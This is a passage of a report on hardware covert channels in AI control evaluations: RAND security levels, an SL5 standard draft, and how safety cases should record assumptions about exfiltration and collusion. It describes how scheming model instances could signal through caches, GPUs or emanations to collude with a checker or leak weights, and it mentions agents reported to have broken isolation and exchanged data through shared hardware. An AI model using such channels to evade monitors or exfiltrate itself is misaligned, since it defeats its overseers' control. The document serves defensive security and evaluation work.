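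Most of the measures relevant to hardware channels are in the top two levels, SL4 and SL5. At SL4, the weights sit on separate hardware, and a physical limit, such as a slow cable, caps how much data the protected system can send out. RAND suggests a yearly cap of perhaps 5% of the weights' size. SL5 keeps that cap and moves the weights, except for copies in production use, to a completely isolated network. No more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave this network by any route, including storage devices that people carry out.

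The SL4 cap is very tight. An allowance of 5% a year averages about 890 bits per second for a 70-gigabyte model and about 25 kilobits per second for a two-terabyte model. A token, the fragment of text a model produces at each step, takes up about four bytes, so the larger model could send out roughly 800 tokens per second in total. MIRI assumes that a single GPU may serve thousands of tokens per second. A company could send more text by compressing it or by running several protected systems, each with its own cap, but the second method also multiplies the amount that could leak.

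RAND's experts disagreed sharply about this measure. Some called it incredibly useful and thought it would hardly restrict legitimate use, while others thought it would be ineffective and severely harm such use. They may have had different uses in mind, because a cap of this size could suit a research cluster whose results are short, but a popular chatbot would exceed it immediately.

RAND concluded in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

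### The SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn RAND's top security level, SL5, into requirements. It was written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies and wants them to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The March draft, version 0.1, concentrates on measures that companies must plan years ahead, such as those involving buildings and chips.

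The draft calls for an air-gapped network. Inside it, "weight enclaves" contain the machines that need direct access to the weights. These machines may run only code that the company has tested and signed, and hardware caps how fast data can leave. The machines that process the protected models sit in shielded racks, in rooms with radio shielding and their own power conditioning.

Models that do research also need to run experiments with code that nobody has reviewed. Thiergart and colleagues keep these experiments outside the enclaves, on physical or virtual machines with limited privileges elsewhere on the air-gapped network.

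This separation is probably the draft's most useful idea against covert channels, because it keeps the weights out of reach of the code a model writes. It does less to stop coordination. Since the draft allows virtual machines, two experiments could share a processor and signal through its cache.

The draft describes misaligned models that may try to sabotage research or exfiltrate themselves as "a distinct form of insider threat". Thiergart and colleagues expect defences against states to cover much of this threat, and leave measures specific to misaligned AI to later revisions. Shielding and bandwidth limits do help against both states and misaligned models, but personnel vetting and guarded doors help less against models.

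The draft adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls but does not include SC-31, the control on covert channel analysis. It covers only part of the catalogue so far, and a later version could add SC-31. For now, a company could follow the draft without measuring a covert channel.

Several decisions that affect the cost are still open:

- how low to set the bandwidth limit
- whether shielded racks must meet the full NSA specification
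- whether to isolate an enclave by rack, room or building

The bandwidth limit could also make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, because any data above the limit would have to travel on encrypted drives.

Companies also cannot yet buy all the chips that the draft requires. For example, the draft requires the GPU to enforce memory isolation alone, but on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs isolation depends on the server's main processor. Available hardware also cannot stop an attacker from combining permitted operations into one that leaks data. Thiergart and colleagues write that such features take years to develop.

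Government guidance is at an early stage too. NIST (2026) put the SL5 standard on a workshop agenda, and its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a public draft from July, offers what it calls basic recommendations.

### A data centre that only runs finished models

*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (RAND, August 2026) is more optimistic about SL5 than RAND's 2024 report. It describes facilities that would protect trained models against the most advanced states, and concludes that companies could build them today with proven technology. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts, connects them through data diodes, and uses mathematical proofs to check the most important components and the rules for passing data between parts.

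The newer report can be more optimistic partly because its data centres would only run finished models, whereas the 2024 report also had to protect training and research. The newer report concedes that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access would make the design unsuitable for general use. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and calls for detailed design work and prototypes.

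Fixed software also removes much of the covert channel problem, because a model that cannot run its own code has few ways to control the hardware. But a company that restricts a model this way cannot use it to write and test software.

### What a company can do now

A company can already keep weights and keys off the machines that run a model's code, keep those machines separate from any with internet access, and cap how much data leaves the building. With these measures in place, a model's ability to signal through a cache hardly affects the security of the weights.

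Coordination between instances is more expensive to prevent in general, but a control protocol usually depends on keeping only a few of them from coordinating. If one model checks another's work, the company can give the checker its own machine. This costs far less than separating 1,200 agents and doesn't rely on time protection. The two models could still signal through the work the checker reads, which no hardware defence would stop.

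Shielding against radio and power-line leaks looks affordable if MIRI's prices are roughly right, but somebody has to build a prototype and attack it first. Companies that rent space in shared data centres have the most reason to pay for one.

The defences that take longest to put in place are processors that prevent timing leaks between programs running at the same time, GPUs that meet the SL5 draft, and buildings designed around shielding. Chip makers and architects need years of notice, so whether companies assume that a scheming model could use these channels matters most for what they ask of those suppliers, and much less for how they arrange the machines they already have.

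## What a control evaluation should state about hardware channels

A control evaluation covers only the routes it tested, so evaluators should state which hardware channels the attackers could use and which deployments the result applies to.

### Why the result is conditional

Suppose a company uses one instance of a model to write software and a second instance to check it. The evaluators assume the two can communicate only through the software, and find that sabotage gets past the checker in 1% of attempts. The company learns nothing from this result about a deployment where the instances can also signal to each other through a shared GPU.

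Let F0 be the failure rate when the instances cannot communicate, F1 the rate when they can, and q the probability that they can in the real deployment. The overall failure rate is

F = (1 − q) × F0 + q × F1

The evaluators measured only F0. When q is 5%, F is 1% if communication makes no difference and about 6% if it makes the protocol fail every time. To be sure of keeping F below 2% without measuring F1, the company would have to show that q is below about 1%.

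Safety engineers in other fields routinely state such conditions. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that they assure a system only for particular environmental conditions, called its operational design domain. They also draw a boundary around the parts of the world they treat as the system. Engineers leave some risks unaddressed if the boundary is too small, and have to answer for things they can't control if it is too large. A company that owns its servers decides which programs run together, so that decision belongs inside the boundary. On a rented machine, the cloud provider may decide, and the company can only record what the provider promises.

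Long adds that safety engineers usually consider harm from intended use rather than from adversarial use. A scheming model is an adversary that may try to change the conditions, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke out of isolation before the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators who assume that two instances can't communicate therefore need evidence that the isolation holds against a model trying to break it, not just a diagram of the intended layout.

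### Three assumptions instead of one

A line such as "hardware channels are out of scope" combines three assumptions, and a company may have good reason to accept one and reject another:

1. The model cannot move its weights out through hardware.
2. The model cannot move a small secret, such as a key, out through hardware.
3. Instances of the model cannot exchange signals through hardware.

The company can often defend the first assumption by calculating the transfer time, even if a slow channel stays open.

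The second depends mainly on what the model's code can read, so the useful evidence is a list of the secrets it can reach. If the list includes a key, the company should look for possible receivers.

The third is the hardest to defend on shared hardware, but it matters only for protocols that rely on instances not coordinating. A protocol that uses a more trusted model as the checker may not need it.

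The safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for developers of the most capable models, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), also treats theft and coordination separately. It lists vulnerability to exfiltration among the features of a model's situation that can create risk, and "colluding" with other AI systems among a model's possible tendencies. It defines self-exfiltration in terms of the weights and "associated assets", so it is not entirely clear whether an unrelated key counts.

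### Four deployments

Hardware assumptions may need to differ between deployments of the same model. The table compares four deployments in which the model can run code. The sandbox has no internet access in the first three.

| Deployment | Physical routes | What they add to routes already open | Hardware facts to document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated host | Caches, memory and GPU links between programs on the machine; its emanations | Signals between instances that should be separate; perhaps a slow leak from the building | Which programs share the machine; its processor, memory and GPU models; storage and power it shares with other machines |
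| Shared cloud host | The same, with other customers' programs alongside | Possibly a path to a neighbour with internet access | Who decides which programs share the machine; whether the provider can move them; which components each customer has alone |
| Air-gapped laboratory | Radio, magnetic fields, power lines, sound, light and heat; shared hardware inside | Possibly the only way out apart from people and storage devices | Distance to the nearest space outsiders can enter; test results for shielding and filters; devices people may bring in |
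| Assistant with internet access | Those of whichever machine runs its code | Very little for weights or secrets; signals that network monitoring would miss | Whether that machine holds weights or keys; whether a checker runs on it |

Evaluators should list the programs running on the machine rather than just describe it as "dedicated", which is ambiguous. A cloud company may use the word for a machine reserved for one customer, who might then run 50 sandboxes on it. This keeps other customers off the machine, but the customer's own instances still share it.

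On a shared cloud host, the company may be unable to find out what runs next to its sandbox. If so, it should treat the third assumption as false, and also the second if the sandbox can read anything secret. It might still accept the first, because a neighbour would have to send the weights over a network that may cap traffic. But the cap helps only if it covers the neighbour's traffic, which a customer can't normally arrange.

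The air-gapped laboratory needs the most detailed record of the building, because the easiest-route argument is weakest there. The record should include on-site measurements, not just published rates from desktop computers.

For the assistant, one sentence may be enough to exclude hardware exfiltration, because the model already has a faster route through the internet and the evaluation tests that route. The exclusion should no longer apply if the company later removes internet access. Signals between instances should still be addressed separately, because a company that reads every network message could miss a signal sent through a cache.

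A company often has several of these deployments at once. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, with sandboxes as the main heading under research. A single hardware assumption about the model probably wouldn't fit all three.

### Measuring a channel or granting one

Evaluators can include a hardware channel in two ways. They can have specialists build a sender and receiver on the company's own machines and measure how much data gets through. Or they can skip building a hardware attack and give the attacking team an ordinary software link that carries a stated number of bits, as a stand-in for whatever the hardware might allow.

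Measurement can show how a particular machine behaves, for example that a partition doesn't work, or that noise on a busy server hides a signal that was clear in a laboratory. But a measured rate is only a lower bound, and specialists who find no channel may have missed one. The company also then has a working attack that it must keep secure.

A granted channel tests the protocol instead of the hardware. Suppose, with invented figures, that sabotage succeeds in 1% of attempts with no channel, 2% when the attackers may send 10 bits per task, and 15% when they may send 1,000. A company that tolerates 5% has learned that its protocol can withstand 10 bits per task but not 1,000. If each task takes an hour, the hardware must then carry no more than

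10 / 3,600 ≈ 0.003 bits per second

This limit is hard to meet. Of the three cloud channels that Ristenpart and colleagues timed in 2009, only the disk channel, at about two bits an hour, would have met it. The memory channel would have carried about 22 bits in an hour and the cache channel 720. The company would do better to move the checker to another machine than to try to slow the channel.

A company with a shared machine may need both methods. Granting shows how much communication the protocol can withstand, while measurement, or a calculated upper limit, indicates whether the hardware stays within that amount. Granting is most useful for the third assumption, because for weights and secrets, working out what a given number of bits could carry doesn't require a team of attackers.

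An evaluation that grants the model a covert channel has to specify which instances may send and receive, how many bits they may send in total, and how many in any short period. Evaluators can realistically test only a few amounts, because each needs enough trials to estimate the success rate. Even if 20 of 1,000 attempts succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.2% to 3.1%.

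Ordinary security testing has a close parallel in the "assumed breach" exercise, in which testers start with access to the company's internal network instead of having to break in. According to TrustedSec, a security company, testers first responded to better defences by spending more time on each exercise, which not every client could afford. SpecterOps' *How We Think about Red Teaming* (2026) gives a similar reason for starting inside: getting in can use up a significant portion of the exercise. SpecterOps says this is "not a shortcut", because it expects every organization to suffer a breach eventually.

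The parallel helps answer the objection that evaluators can't compare protocols once they assume the attack works. The security vendor Strobes points out that a consistent starting point makes detection rates comparable across exercises. Granting the model the same number of bits in every evaluation likewise makes control protocols comparable.

Strobes also warns that an assumed-breach exercise can't show whether an attacker could get in. Likewise, an evaluation that grants the model a covert channel can't show that the channel exists, and evaluators should say so when they report a failure. The case for assuming a breach is stronger in ordinary security, where break-ins are common. For hardware channels, it depends on the deployment, and is strong for two instances on one GPU but weak for a radio signal with no known receiver.

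### Where the assumption belongs in a safety case

A company can record its hardware assumptions in a safety case, which the UK Ministry of Defence, quoted by AISI, defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". That environment includes the machines that run the model. AISI acknowledged in February 2025 that nobody could yet write a complete safety case for frontier AI, and it listed how far evaluations generalize as one of the open questions.

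If the evaluators leave out cache channels, the safety case should state whether they did so because the model couldn't use them or because the two instances run on separate machines. Different events would undermine each reason, since the first relies on a claim about the model's inability and the second on a safeguard.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) offers a useful format. It works through a safety case for a company called RobotCorp and lists the open objections, or "defeaters", beside the claims they threaten. One is that an AI might act faster than its overseers can respond, which the table marks "Acknowledged, unresolved". An objection on the list doesn't mean that the case will fail, but a reviewer can see that it is there. A hardware assumption could have a similar entry:

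| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim that depends on it | The checker judges the software independently of the writer |
| Assumption | The two instances exchange at most 10 bits per task through hardware |
| Reason | They run on separate servers with no GPU link or storage in common |
| Evidence | Placement records; 20 of 1,000 attacks succeeded with 10 bits granted |
| Open objection | The servers share a power circuit, which nobody has measured |
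| Owner | Head of infrastructure |
| Reopen if | Either instance moves, the servers change or the checker gets new tools |

The owner matters because a control team and a facility team can easily each leave hardware channels to the other. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that in established safety work a "risk owner" decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. British regulation uses the standard "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets the owner stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth. This standard is a sensible answer to the worry that a large enough possible loss would justify closing every channel, though someone still has to judge the costs and probabilities.

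Feakins and colleagues criticize AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of deployment. They contrast this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not merely because it passed its tests. The criticism applies to hardware assumptions because, by the time evaluators test a finished model, the company has already bought the chips and decided how to share them.

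A control evaluation should also have a separate entry for training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news account of the guidelines, the documentation should cover the sandbox and the infrastructure beneath it, and a second staff member should look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent report. That report would be a good place to challenge an assumption about shared hardware.

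In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) expects safety cases to rest on unprincipled judgements and to give companies a stamp of approval while they continue dangerous work, which is a serious objection to relying on any of this. Hardware assumptions are less open to this objection than most, since an auditor can check from placement records whether two programs ran on the same machine. But a well-documented hardware entry doesn't make a safety case reliable if its other claims are guesses.

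### What should reopen the assumption

Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* already have to report their assumptions about how a model will be used and integrated, and the foreseeable conditions under which their safety justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, they must update the report. The research centre CSET notes that the risk process also applies before a release in the EU and before significant updates.

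The code's other examples of grounds for an update include new tools, further training, a change in how the company uses the model, and serious incidents or near misses involving a similar model. New servers are not among them, so a company should list hardware changes among its own conditions to prevent later disputes about whether a new generation of GPUs counts.

An assumption that rests on isolation needs another look when:

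- the company changes the processors, memory, GPUs or the way it divides them
- it moves a program, or gives a neighbouring program internet access
- researchers publish an attack that crosses the relevant partition
- the building, its shielding or the rules about devices change

A claim that a model can't use hardware covert channels needs to be reviewed for every more capable model, and whenever an existing model gets more computing time or permission to run its own GPU programs. OpenAI's report in October 2026 that its agents had exchanged data through shared hardware should have led any company with models of similar ability to review that claim.

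OpenAI has revisited its safeguards for such reasons before. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) sets out stronger security for research environments, citing the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach OpenAI's critical threshold for cyber ability. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development, so a review scheduled only before release could come too late.

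Someone also has to notice the change and know how to respond. The code's regular update for the most capable models is due at least every six months, but software that assigns programs to machines can put a writer and its checker on the same GPU within seconds. A company can have that software refuse the placement, or alert the risk owner when it happens. For problems that no software would catch, such as a newly published attack, 卜 reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for a plan to pause every affected training run as soon as the safety case may no longer hold.
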